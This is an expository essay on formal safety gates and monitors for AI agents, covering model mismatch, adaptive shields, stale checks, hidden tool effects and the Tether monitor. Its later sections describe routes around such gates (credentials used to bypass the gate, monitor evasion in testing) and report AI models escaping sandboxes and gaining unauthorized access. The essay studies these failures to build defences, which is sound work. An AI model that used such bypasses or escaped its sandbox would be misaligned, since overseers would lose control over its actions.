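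A better argument for proof is that testing covers only some inputs, and a capable AI looking for a way in may find an input the testers missed. Advocates of proof conclude that a complex system without one is probably unsafe against such an attacker. If they are right, proof is necessary, but it may still not be sufficient. The argument is most persuasive for software that an attacker can reach only through a digital connection, because the program and its possible inputs can both be described exactly.

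### Probability bounds, backup controllers and short deployments

A proof can also establish that, according to the model, the probability of harm is below some limit. Defenders therefore argue that complete certainty and a rough estimate are not the only options. The model can give a range for a probability instead of a single value, and the proof then has to hold for every value in that range.

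These bounds become weaker over long tasks. Lin and colleagues give an example of an agent that takes two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. If both steps succeed when a single coin flip lands heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first step needs that flip to land heads and the second needs tails, the task always fails. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a quarter, which is wrong in both cases.

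If the steps can depend on each other in any way, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as the sum of their failure probabilities. For 1,000 steps with a 0.01% risk each, that chance is at most 10%. With a 0.1% risk each, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

Defenders suggest short deployments partly because they give the world less time to change in ways the model doesn't cover. The verifier approves the system for a limited period, after which the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes another check. Short deployments don't help with delayed harm, such as a flaw that an agent leaves in a program and somebody exploits a year later.

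Defenders also propose pairing the AI with a simple backup controller. The gate then only has to prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the AI's next step. For the vehicle approaching a wall, the backup is full braking, which works from exactly the states that meet the stopping condition. This approach doesn't require predicting the AI's later actions or computing the whole winning region.

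As in Fulton and Platzer's cruise control, a monitor compares events with the model, but here the backup takes over when they don't match. The proof assumes the model is correct and the monitor tests that assumption, so one critic's objection that a real guarantee would make such a monitor pointless isn't quite fair. But the monitor can detect an error only after the error has had some effect, so the system has to be able to survive the first one. If a car brakes slightly less sharply than expected, the backup may still have room to stop it, but if an agent sends money to a fraudster, the backup may have no way to get it back.

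### Matching the proof to the machine

Even a correct proof about a DNA synthesizer doesn't show that the synthesizer in a particular laboratory matches the design. Someone may have altered its circuits or installed different software. The customer of an online chatbot has even less evidence about the system they are using. Sceptics conclude that outsiders would need continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

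Defenders suggest using cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular system. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme on these methods, still treats this as an open problem. One organization may have to give a proof to another, and the recipient needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question.

This objection matters most for regulators and for treaties between rivals. A company that runs its own gate can compile the verified code itself and control the machine that runs it. The company still has to trust the compiler and the hardware, but it doesn't have to trust another company's claim about what code is running.

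### What cheap proofs have changed

In 2024, the work of writing proofs was a serious objection on its own. A programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. But the work needed to verify software grew steeply with its size. Sceptics expected AI to help with proofs but thought it would not help enough with models and specifications until it was too late.

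They were right that proofs would become easier first. The best success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics in formal language, had risen from 26% to 63% in about a year by the time defenders replied to the critics. AI systems now also write machine-checked proofs about working software, including the proofs for Moon and Varshney's gate.

This progress changed the plans of Safeguarded AI, the programme that Nora Ammann now directs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started it in 2024 and has backed it with £59 million. The agency had planned to pay a team to develop specialized AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says he cancelled this work because he expected general AI models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway, and because he would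 probably have funded none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the work into software tools for modelling and verification.

Dalrymple also points out that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. That is true of the property the AI has to prove, but a valid proof can still be worthless if that property is too weak or the model of the world is wrong.

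Ammann similarly argues that as AI produces more proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully. AI can help with this work too, by drafting models and finding surprising cases that a specification permits. Defenders don't want to automate it completely, because a mistaken or misaligned AI could then introduce errors into the premises that no proof checker would detect.

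The programme has also scaled back its original aim of building a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verifiable gatekeepers. According to Ammann, timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has dropped a planned call for projects that would control physical systems. It is instead funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

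ARIA attributes this change to AI advancing faster than expected, which it says disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. It doesn't attribute the change to the sceptics' arguments. A gatekeeper can't protect anybody from a powerful model that other people download and run without one. That is a serious objection to gatekeepers as a defence against AI in general, but not to a company's gatekeeper for its own agent.

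Still, the programme has moved to the area where even the sceptics expect formal verification to be useful. Software has an exact description, and a proof can cover properties such as "no input makes this program write outside its own memory". ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* asks whether AI can now extend such proofs to industry-grade software at a useful speed and scale. The funded teams will work in eight-week sprints so they can adjust their goals as AI improves, and the programme ends in late 2027.

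Ammann hopes to extend the methods later to energy, transport, medical devices, and scientific models of the climate or epidemics. For the scientific models, where causes are often uncertain, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Such a proof could show that the parts of an epidemic model don't contradict each other, but not that the disease will spread as the model predicts.

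## Does the model match the environment?

Defenders and sceptics agree that a gate's proof holds only where the model fits the environment, but they disagree about how often it does. The answer depends partly on the kind of error, because different errors weaken the induction argument in different ways.

A missing transition is an outcome that can occur but that the model leaves out. The gate checks the invariant only in M(s, a), the modelled outcomes of action a in state s. If the action leads to a state outside M(s, a), the inductive argument fails at that step, though the invariant may still hold by luck. If the gate also computes each new state from its model instead of observing it, it now has the wrong state, and every later check builds on that error.

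If the model's probabilities are wrong, a probabilistic shield may underestimate an action's risk and permit it. An absolute shield isn't affected, because it guards against every outcome in the model, however unlikely.

A state is stale if it has changed between the check and the action. Even if the model is perfect, the gate checks the action in state s, but the tool carries it out in another state, t, and nobody has checked M(t, a). Suppose the gate approves a rule that opens the test server to the internet because an operator has removed the server's old link to the payroll database. If a colleague restores the link before the rule takes effect, the two changes together expose the payroll database, although each looked safe when it was checked.

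### How small errors in probabilities add up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a model gives a drone a 5% chance of drifting off course and the true chance is 5.1%, the distance is 0.001.

Suppose the agent's policy is fixed and, for every state and action, the model's distribution P̂ is within ε of the true distribution P. Let qₖ(s) be the true probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from s, and let q̂ₖ(s) be the model's estimate of that probability. Then qₖ(s) and q̂ₖ(s) differ by at most kε.

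The proof is by induction on k. With no steps left, both figures are 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, so they agree. They also agree at any later stage if s is already unsafe. Otherwise the agent takes some action a, and

qₖ(s) − q̂ₖ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [qₖ₋₁(s′) − q̂ₖ₋₁(s′)] + Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] · q̂ₖ₋₁(s′).

The first sum is an average of the errors for k − 1 steps, so its size is at most (k − 1)ε. The second sum is the change in the average of q̂ₖ₋₁ when P replaces P̂. Since q̂ₖ₋₁ lies between 0 and 1, this change is at most ε, so the total is at most kε.

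Over a horizon of h steps, the model's risk estimate is therefore off by at most hε. With ε = 0.001 and h = 50, that is 5 percentage points, so a flight that the model rates at 1% risk could have a risk as high as 6%. The actual error can come close to this bound. If the model predicts no risk but each step has a 0.1% chance of a crash, the risk over 50 steps is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

Getting ε that small takes a lot of data. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1.8 million trials to estimate one probability, for just one action in one state, to within 0.001 at 95% confidence.

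A shorter horizon makes hε smaller, but the shield can then miss danger that lies further ahead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests deferred risk with an agent that chooses between two roads, each taking 100 steps. With a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead, the trained agent reached an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes, the same rate as with no shield. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead reduced this to zero.

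The bound is useful when the model is slightly wrong about chance events, such as wind. Errors in models of software are often different. If a model specifies the wrong effect for a configuration command, it may be wrong every time somebody uses that command. The distance for that action is then 1, and the bound gives no information.

### How well network models fit real routers

Networks should be among the easier environments to model accurately, and engineers have worked for more than a decade on Batfish, which predicts routers' forwarding tables from their configuration files. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the best field evidence on how far such a model can be trusted.

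Researchers surveyed 30 network engineers and interviewed ten more. Two-thirds of the 30 had heard of network verification, but only 30% had tried to use it. Among those who knew the tools, 74% named missing support for their network's features or protocols as one of the biggest barriers. Two of the ten interviewees had tried Batfish in production, and neither was still using it. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and recruited through online forums and personal referrals.

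The team, whose members work at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, also reports that its attempts from 2017 to 2021 to use Batfish on a large cloud provider's global network did not succeed. In 2025 it tried again with 1,500 configurations from production routers. All of them failed during parsing, before any verification began, because they used features that Batfish doesn't support.

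A gate that can't parse a configuration can reject it, which makes the gate useless for that network but not dangerous. Silent errors are the dangerous ones, and Krentsel and colleagues found one in a network of just three routers.

Three routers were connected in a line, and each connection had an address. In the first router's configuration, the address came before the line that made the connection a routed one. Batfish's model assumed the opposite order and ignored the address, so it predicted that the middle router couldn't reach the first. The vendor's software accepted the configuration, and all three routers could reach each other.

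This is a false alarm for an operator who wants traffic to arrive. But the payroll invariant forbids a connection, so the same mistake there would hide a violation. The model would omit a path from the internet to the database that exists in the real routers.

Users filed more than 800 issues about Batfish's network model and parsing over seven years. Krentsel and colleagues see this as a sign of how hard it is to model even some of the protocols correctly, not as the developers' fault. The count is hard to interpret because a popular tool attracts more reports, and a crash counts the same as a wrong prediction.

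Brown and colleagues, who develop Batfish, say that users rarely report modelling problems. They build small laboratory networks that run real device software, and configure the features of interest both in the recommended way and with deliberate deviations. They then compare each device's actual state, including its routes and the results of test packets, with Batfish's prediction. They do the same with data from customers' live networks, and repeat all the comparisons every day to catch code changes that break something that used to work. They also test two separate programs for analysing where packets go against each other. This can catch mistakes in the analysis, but probably not errors in a forwarding table that both programs use.

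They acknowledge that this protects users only if someone has thought to test for the deviation that occurs in practice. *Validating the validator* reports that vendors' manuals are often incomplete or ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so Batfish's developers base their models on what devices actually do.

One of their examples is a short set of rules that add tags to routes passing through FRR, an open-source routing program. A route arrives with tag A, and an early rule adds tag B. The next rule appears to add tag C to any route with tag B, but it never applies because it refers to an undefined list of tags. The last rule checks for tag B using a defined list and adds tag D. This rule applies because FRR also considers tags that earlier rules have just added. To predict the result, a modeller has to know how FRR treats undefined lists and whether its rules can match newly added tags,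 and neither is easy to find in the documentation.

Alibaba's tool Hoyan shows that a company can keep a model accurate enough to prevent real incidents. But Hoyan only has to model the devices in Alibaba's own network, while Batfish has to work for everybody's networks.

### Running the routers' own software

Krentsel and colleagues propose running the router software itself instead of a model of it. Nearly all major vendors now supply this software in a form that runs on ordinary servers. Their prototype starts a virtual copy of every router, loads the planned configurations, and waits until the routers have finished exchanging routes. It then copies out the forwarding tables, which replaces the error-prone step of predicting them. Batfish's verification engine checks all possible packets against these tables, as before.

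In a test with six routers, the team took down one session between two of them, and the system correctly identified which connections the network would lose. The system also scales reasonably well. The team ran 1,000 devices on a cluster of 17 machines. They also copied a 30-router section of a production network, with routers from several vendors and millions of recorded routes. After a one-time start-up of 12 to 17 minutes, the copy settled in about three minutes. Three minutes is acceptable for a planned change, but an agent that makes many small changes would spend most of its time waiting.

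Running the vendors' code also reveals faults that no general model would contain. On the team's network, one vendor's routers once sent an unusual but valid message that crashed another vendor's routers and caused a partial outage. An emulation of both vendors' routers could reproduce the crash if it included the same message.

Emulation still misses several things:

- Hardware faults. The team once saw a router whose memory chips did not receive the forwarding entries that its software had computed.
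- Timing. Some networks can settle into different states depending on which message arrives first, and one run shows only one of them. Some bugs also appear only after a router has been running for a long time.
- Combinations of failures. Each one needs its own run. In VeriFlow's test network of 381 links, there are 381 single failures and 72,390 possible pairs. A mathematical model handles such searches better.
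- Wrong inputs. The emulation starts from a list of links and a record of the routes that neighbouring networks announce, and either can be incomplete or out of date.

Emulation therefore removes many errors about how routers behave, but it can still be wrong about what the network contains. Krentsel and colleagues call their results preliminary and still consider models useful, especially for exploring many failures at once.

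### A mine with methane and high water

Engineers can't list every outcome in advance, so another approach is to detect when the model has failed and repair it. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) does this for a textbook problem. A pump has to keep a mine from flooding, but it must not run when there is methane in the air, because it could cause an explosion.

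With G for "at every step" and X for "at the next step", the shield enforces two rules:

G(highwater → X pump)

G(methane → X ¬pump)

It also relies on two assumptions about the mine. Two steps of pumping in a row are enough to bring the water down, and high water never coincides with methane:

G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane)

As long as these assumptions hold, the shield can always permit at least one pump setting. If methane seeps in while the water is high, one rule requires the pump to be on and the other requires it to be off, so no setting obeys both. The mine has then left the winning region, so the proof no longer applies and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

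Georgescu and colleagues add a repair loop:

1. A monitor compares each observation with the assumptions. If one has failed, it pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. A second program tests whether some shield could still enforce all the rules. If so, it builds that shield and the agent continues.
4. If not, it works out how the environment could force a violation, and the learning program uses this to weaken the rules until a shield exists.

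In the mine, no shield can enforce both rules if methane and high water can occur together, so the loop has to weaken one. The new version requires the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane, so the repaired shield lets the water rise while methane is present.

Most people would probably choose that too, because an explosion is worse than a flood, but the formulas don't encode this preference. The two rules have the same form, so a repair that kept the pumping rule and ran the pump in methane would seem to weaken the specification just as little. The people in charge should decide beforehand which rules a repair may weaken.

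The researchers also wanted to guarantee that high water would always be cleared eventually. No shield could do this, because methane might stay forever, so they added an assumption that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row. The repaired system depends on this assumption, which could also be false, but an engineer can question it because it is written down.

In their experiment, agents trained in a mine where the original assumptions held and then moved to one where those assumptions could fail. With a fixed shield that enforced both rules, the agents complied throughout training but failed every test afterwards. With the repair loop, they complied throughout training and testing in all ten runs. However, the tests measured compliance with the repaired rules, so rising water during a methane leak didn't count as a failure.

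A version of the game *Seaquest* gave a similar result. The shield modeled the submarine's oxygen use as a constant rate, but in the test the rate doubled once the supply fell to a certain level. Fixed shields based on the wrong rate almost always let the submarine run out of oxygen. The repair loop corrected the rate, kept the rule about oxygen, and dropped only the goals of reaching some divers who were now too far away.

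The loop responds only after something unexpected has happened, and water keeps rising in the mine while the agent is paused and the software searches for a repair. Georgescu and colleagues warn that this search could be slow for large specifications.

### What other adaptive shields must assume

A gate can prepare for several possible environments from the start instead of repairing a model after it fails. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) begins with a finite set of models, each with its own safety proof. The gate permits an action only if it is safe under every model in the set. After each step, the gate discards any model that doesn't fit what happened, so it becomes less restrictive over time. The agent can also favour safe actions whose results will distinguish between the models.

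Suppose a car travels at v = 20 m/s, and its brakes may slow it at A = 5 m/s² or at only 3 m/s². Its stopping distance, v²/(2A), is 40 metres in the first case and about 67 metres in the second. The gate keeps 67 metres clear until a light touch of the brakes rules out the lower deceleration.

In a simulated cruise control with an unknown error in how the car responded to its controls, this method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes. Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method, which uses a single model, had 204 crashes.

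The safety theorem assumes that one of the starting models is accurate. If the car's brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 metres to stop, but the gate may let it get within 67 metres of an obstacle. Braking would then contradict both models, and the gate would discard them. With no models left, every action would count as "safe under all remaining models", so the basic published algorithm would permit any action. A real system would need an emergency fallback for that case.

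A short list is also a crude way to represent an unknown number. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts the unknown number into the proof as a symbol. In one example, a train must stop before a certain point on the track. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. An expert proves once that the train is safe if it can stop in time with the weakest braking that the current bounds on θ and φ allow. Software then tightens the bounds as measurements come in.

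A train is travelling at 30 metres per second, and its controller can command braking of 1 metre per second squared. If θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 metres per second squared, and the train needs 1,125 metres to stop. Once measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.02, the guaranteed braking rises to 0.88, and the stopping distance falls to 511 metres.

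The method handles infinitely many possible trains, but they must all obey the same equation. It also assumes that θ and φ stay constant and that measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a known spread. If rain makes the rails slippery halfway through the journey, bounds from the dry section may be too optimistic. Another version lets the slope of the track vary from place to place, but someone must supply limits on how steep the track can be and how quickly the slope can change.

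When an action's outcome is random, the unknowns are probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) samples every action many times in a simulator and calculates a range for each probability. Its shield keeps the risk below the limit for every set of probabilities within those ranges. In the experiments, the ranges contained all the true values with 95% confidence.

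A shield that used only the best single estimates often missed its safety target when it had small or moderate amounts of data, while the robust shields met theirs. However, the robust shields earned lower reward, and with very little data the ranges could be so wide that no shield met the target.

More samples narrow the ranges, but they can't prove that an outcome is impossible, because one that never appeared in 20,000 trials may just be rare. The method therefore needs either a list of all possible outcomes or a known minimum probability for any outcome that can occur. It handles wrong probabilities well, but it can't rule out missing transitions by itself. The samples must also come from the environment where the agent will work, because a simulator's probabilities may differ from the real ones.

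*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that learns the probabilities while the agent works, instead of in advance. The system must be given the possible outcomes, and the environment must not change. A cautious shield can't distinguish dangerous actions from untried ones, so in 5% of steps the agent picks a random action without consulting the shield. The system therefore can't guarantee safety during training.

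Even after training, a cautious shield didn't always make the agent safer. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the agent with the default cautious shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, compared with 7.3% for an agent with no shield. The shielded agent had found a mediocre route early on and then gathered the most data about it. This made the route look safer than the alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it.

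All four methods replace a single model with a family of models, and their guarantees hold only if the real environment belongs to that family. This is a much weaker assumption than that one model is exact, and engineers can often justify it for trains or car brakes. It is harder to justify for an office agent, because nobody has an equation for what a colleague or a website might do.

### When the environment changes after the check

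A stale check caused a large outage at Amazon in October 2025, though no language-model agent was involved. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), several copies of a program maintain the internet address records for DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. The copies update these records by applying a series of plans. Before applying a plan, a copy checks once that it is newer than the plan in force.

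One copy made this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones. The first copy's check had been correct when it was made but was now out of date, so the first copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second copy's clean-up deleted the old plan, and with it every address for the service in that region. Customers couldn't make new connections to DynamoDB there for almost three hours, and related failures continued until the next afternoon.

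Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Language-model agents are especially exposed to it because they often take seconds to decide how to act on what they have read. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 AgentDojo benchmark tasks that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged.

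Their most effective remedy was to combine the two calls into a single tool, which cut the average gap in a set of workplace chat tasks from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. Together with two other measures, it reduced the share of runs with such a gap from 12% to 8%. Automatic detection was less effective, as a program that checked only the tools' descriptions found at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences. These figures count opportunities for something to go wrong and don't measure actual harm.

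Web pages are harder still. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can appear over the spot an agent has decided to click. The paper defines an action as vulnerable if the page changes before the action runs and the action then has a different target, meaning the button or value it refers to. The button may also stay the same while the price beside it rises above the user's budget.

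They tested ten open-source browser agents and found the problem throughout. The basic cause is that a browser cannot freeze a page while an agent decides what to do. Their defence records changes to the page during that time, checks the record just before the action, and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This cuts the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to around a tenth of a second. A hostile website controls its own page, however, so it could still try to make a change in that time.

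The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found only these two papers on this problem in agents, so there is little evidence on how often the problem causes damage.

The gap closes completely only if the system that carries out the action checks and acts in one indivisible operation. Operating systems offer this for some file operations, and many databases can do something similar. The gate attaches the version number of the data it checked, and the database rejects the change if that number is no longer current. For the payroll invariant, the version number would have to cover every device that could be part of a path to the database, including the old link.

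If that isn't possible, the gate can test the invariant in every state that other people and programs could bring about during the delay. That restores the induction, but the gate will refuse more actions as the delay grows. Little can change during a check that takes a millisecond, but hours may pass if a person has to approve the action, so the gate should repeat its check after the approval.

### Measuring the fit in a particular domain

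Operators could measure much of this on their own systems. Before each action, the gate can record every outcome its model allows. Afterwards, it can compare that record with what happened and count the outcomes the model left out.

If 3,000 independent actions produce no such surprise, the surprise rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, as long as conditions stay the same. The chance of a surprise in the next 50 actions is then at most 5%. For a longer task of 1,000 actions, the operators would need about 300,000 actions without a surprise to show with the same confidence that the chance of one is below 1%. A surprise isn't always a violation, so the risk of a violation may be lower.

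Ordinary logs can still be misleading, because an agent doesn't choose its actions at random. Suppose the model is wrong about one rare command, so the gate passes something it should block. An agent that keeps trying until something works will eventually find that command, even if it never appears in the logs. The operators should also have a capable agent search a test copy of the system for actions where the prediction and the result differ. This extends what Batfish's engineers do when they invent odd configurations for their laboratory.

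They also need to measure the longest delay between checking an action and that action taking effect, and find out who else can change the system in that time.

A company that controls the whole system and can run a faithful copy of it, as with many router networks, could do all of these tests now. For an agent that works on other companies' websites, the results might not stay valid, since any of those sites can change at any time.

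## What happens when actions or effects fall outside the model?

A model can be correct about every action it lists and still be incomplete. The agent may call a tool that isn't on the list, or a listed tool may do more than its description covers. An effect may also reach the outside world without passing through the gate. Each case affects the guarantee differently.

### Unknown actions, hidden effects and bypasses

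Suppose the gate that protects the payroll database models only firewall changes. The cloud provider introduces a new call that joins two private networks, and the agent tries to use it. The model has no set M(s, a) for this unknown action, so the gate has no outcomes to test. Under a policy of default denial, the gate refuses every call its model lacks, so the state doesn't change and the invariant still holds. If the gate instead lets unknown calls through, the guarantee is void from the first one onwards.

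A hidden effect is harder to stop. Suppose the firewall tool's description mentions only adding a rule, but its code also reloads a saved configuration, which restores an old rule that a colleague had deleted. The gate works out M(s, a) from the description and approves the call. Default denial doesn't help, because the gate recognises the call. The model is missing the transition that actually occurs, so the guarantee doesn't hold unless another layer limits what the tool can do while it runs.

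Hidden effects are fairly common. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard in which each tool can come with a plain-language description. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,200 such tools from 2,214 servers and found that 9.93% had a description that didn't match their code. Another 11.3% had no description. A language model made the comparisons. When it was tested on 400 real tools with known answers, 96% of the mismatches it reported were real, and it found 97% of those that existed.

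Most of these mismatches wouldn't make a gate unsafe. The most common kind is a tool that does less than its description promises. In about a quarter of the mismatches, or roughly 2.5% of all the tools, the main problem was an undisclosed side effect. For example, one tool's description presents it as a local PDF converter, but its code uploads the files to an outside service. A missing feature can also be dangerous if it is a safeguard. One trading tool's description promises that the user will have to approve each order, but its code submits orders directly.

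A bypass is an effect that is never submitted to the gate. For example, the agent might find an administrator's password in a file and use it to log in to the test server directly. The gate can't refuse a call it doesn't receive, and Moon and Varshney's theorem excludes this case by assuming effect exclusivity. Protection then depends on how reliably another layer, usually a sandbox, closes the other routes.

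Sandboxes can fail through ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly offline test environment to the internet. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's newest model was less prone to escape in controlled tests. Help Net Security reports that it used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but a gate's guarantee is supposed to hold whatever the agent tries, so the sandbox still has to block routes around the gate.

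### What default denial costs

Default denial keeps the check sound, but it limits the agent to actions that somebody has described in advance. This limit matters little for an OpenFlow controller, which uses only a handful of message types. A coding agent uses compilers, package managers, test scripts and web services, and someone has to model each one before the agent can use it. A team can avoid most of this modeling by permitting the command shell, which can run all the other tools.

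The shell brings the original problem back, because one permitted call can do almost anything. A correct model of "run a shell command" has to include every outcome a command could produce, such as opening the payroll database to the internet, so the gate would have to refuse every shell call. If the modeller omits those outcomes, the gate can allow shell calls, but its model is false.

Reading each command is a poor way for the gate to narrow down the outcomes. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a confidential inventory that the agent may read but not upload. A rule that blocks uploads after one exact command for copying the inventory into a report would miss the other ways to make the same copy in the shell. If a command starts a script, its effects depend on what the script contains.

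Amazon's Strands Box, a sandbox that enforces its rules with a policy engine called Dogwood, also records which files a command reads and writes. Sistla and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon's competitor Google, point out two gaps. The sandbox keeps these records only for commands that its own shell implements, not for outside programs that it permits. It also doesn't track where a file's contents came from, so catching an upload of a direct copy of the inventory takes one rule, catching a copy of that copy takes a second, and so on. A broader rule could block uploads of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a harmless status report.

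### Modelling effects from a tool's code

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) bases the check on the tool's code instead of its name and description. The system analyzes the code and uses small sandboxes inside it.

In their main example, a tool's description mentions only writing text to a file, but the researchers added a line of code that also reports the text's length to an outside statistics service. Their analyser follows every path through the code without running it and lists the effects it finds, which here are a file write and a network write that depends on the text. The user's software then compares this list with the policy for the current call. If the project is confidential, the policy forbids network writes, so the software refuses the call.

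The analyser can't determine which file the tool will write to, because the agent supplies the path only when it makes the call. On its own, the analysis would have to reject the tool under any policy that limits writing to one folder. To avoid this, the tool's developer wraps the write in a small sandbox that receives the limits for each call and checks the path just before writing. A second analysis confirms that every effect runs inside such a sandbox and that no code alters the limits before they reach it.

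The team compared four setups on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. They replayed recorded agent sessions so that every setup faced the same calls. With no protection, all six runs went ahead, which was right only for the three harmless ones. An ordinary sandbox around the whole tool server also got three right. It stopped a misplaced file, but it also blocked a change the user wanted and missed the leaks in the other two scenarios. The code analysis alone got five right, and the full system got all six.

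Six runs are enough to illustrate the design but not to estimate how often it would fail. The system received a suitable policy for each call, which a real deployment would have to produce. There is no formal proof that the analyser finds every effect, and the prototype handles only tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make the analysis easier. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals. When a tool runs on someone else's server, the user needs evidence that the server runs the code the analyser examined.

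The analysis also stops where the tool calls a shell, a database or a web service. For shell commands, the prototype falls back on a sandbox that holds file changes until the command ends. For web services, it can filter only by domain, so it can't distinguish reading a social media post from publishing one.

### Tether: run first, commit later

Tether is built around a similar sandbox, so it doesn't need the tool's source code. It runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, where changes don't reach the real files. A tracer records the command's system calls, its requests to the operating system to open files, start programs and so on. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request. Tether translates this record into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against a policy. It commits the file changes if the policy permits every action,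 and otherwise discards the layer.

Tether therefore lets a command run and checks its effects before they are committed. For file changes, this makes little difference as long as the layer works. Network requests are harder because Tether has to allow or block each one while the command is still running, based only on what the command has done so far. If a command sends a permitted request and then breaks a rule, Tether can discard the file changes but can't recall the request.

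The policy works with labels. Each file is Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order. With σ(f) for the label of file f, and T for the highest label among everything the agent has read, a simplified version of two rules is:

After copy(f, g), σ(g) = σ(f).

Permit upload(f) only if σ(f) and T are both Public.

In the inventory example, the inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public. The agent uploads the report, which the policy permits. It then copies the inventory over the report, so the report becomes Sensitive. When the agent repeats the upload command, Tether blocks it. The label follows the data through any number of copies, so a status report copied from a public template stays Public and the agent can still upload it.

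System calls don't show which data ended up where. If a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that the contents of the first may have reached the second. Like other cautious models, it therefore refuses some actions unnecessarily.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean and proved, among other things, that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged and that adding a permissive rule can't cancel a refusal. For the 24-rule policy in their experiments, they also proved that seven invariants hold over permitted sequences of any length. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's working memory if none was there at the start.

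These theorems cover only abstract actions. They don't prove that the tracer translates real activity into the right ones. The team tested the translation with randomly generated file operations and with an agent instructed to get around the monitor. As the team fixed gaps in the tracer over three versions, the agent's success rate on ten attack tasks fell from 40% to zero. Proving more about the policy could not have closed those gaps, because the policy engine never received the missing effects.

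Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks of software and system administration tasks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). They also tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second language model reviews the agent's actions. With default settings, it caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy as text, it stopped fewer harmless runs than Tether did (3.5%) but caught only 89.2% of the attacks.

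Of the 74 false alarms, 50 occurred when the agent edited a protected system file that the task hadn't mentioned, and seven when it contacted an undeclared outside host. An operator might well want to know about both. The other 17 came from commands that opened secret files while searching whole folders. These 17 resulted directly from Tether's conservative handling of data flow and amount to about 1% of the harmless runs.

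The results may somewhat overstate how well the policy works. The team used benchmark runs to refine it until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on new tasks. The 199 attacks from one benchmark also have only four goals among them, so they are less varied than a reader might expect.

Tether's policy permits any abstract action that no rule forbids. The proofs cover this default because all 11 actions are in the model. Soundness depends on how Tether treats activity that it can't translate. It blocks two mechanisms that move data without the usual system calls. The main results leave out runs that depend on background processes, which can continue after tracing stops, or on databases, because Tether can't follow data through them.

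A stricter policy bans both. According to Sistla and colleagues, it would intercept another 36.3% of runs in one benchmark and 71.5% in the other, though they don't make clear what the percentages are out of or how many of the runs were harmless. Still, the figures suggest that default denial would interrupt a lot of ordinary software work. Sistla and colleagues consider a further 28.2% and 22.1% of runs impossible for any formal monitor to judge, because doing so requires understanding what the agent wrote, such as a malicious edit to a file it was allowed to change.

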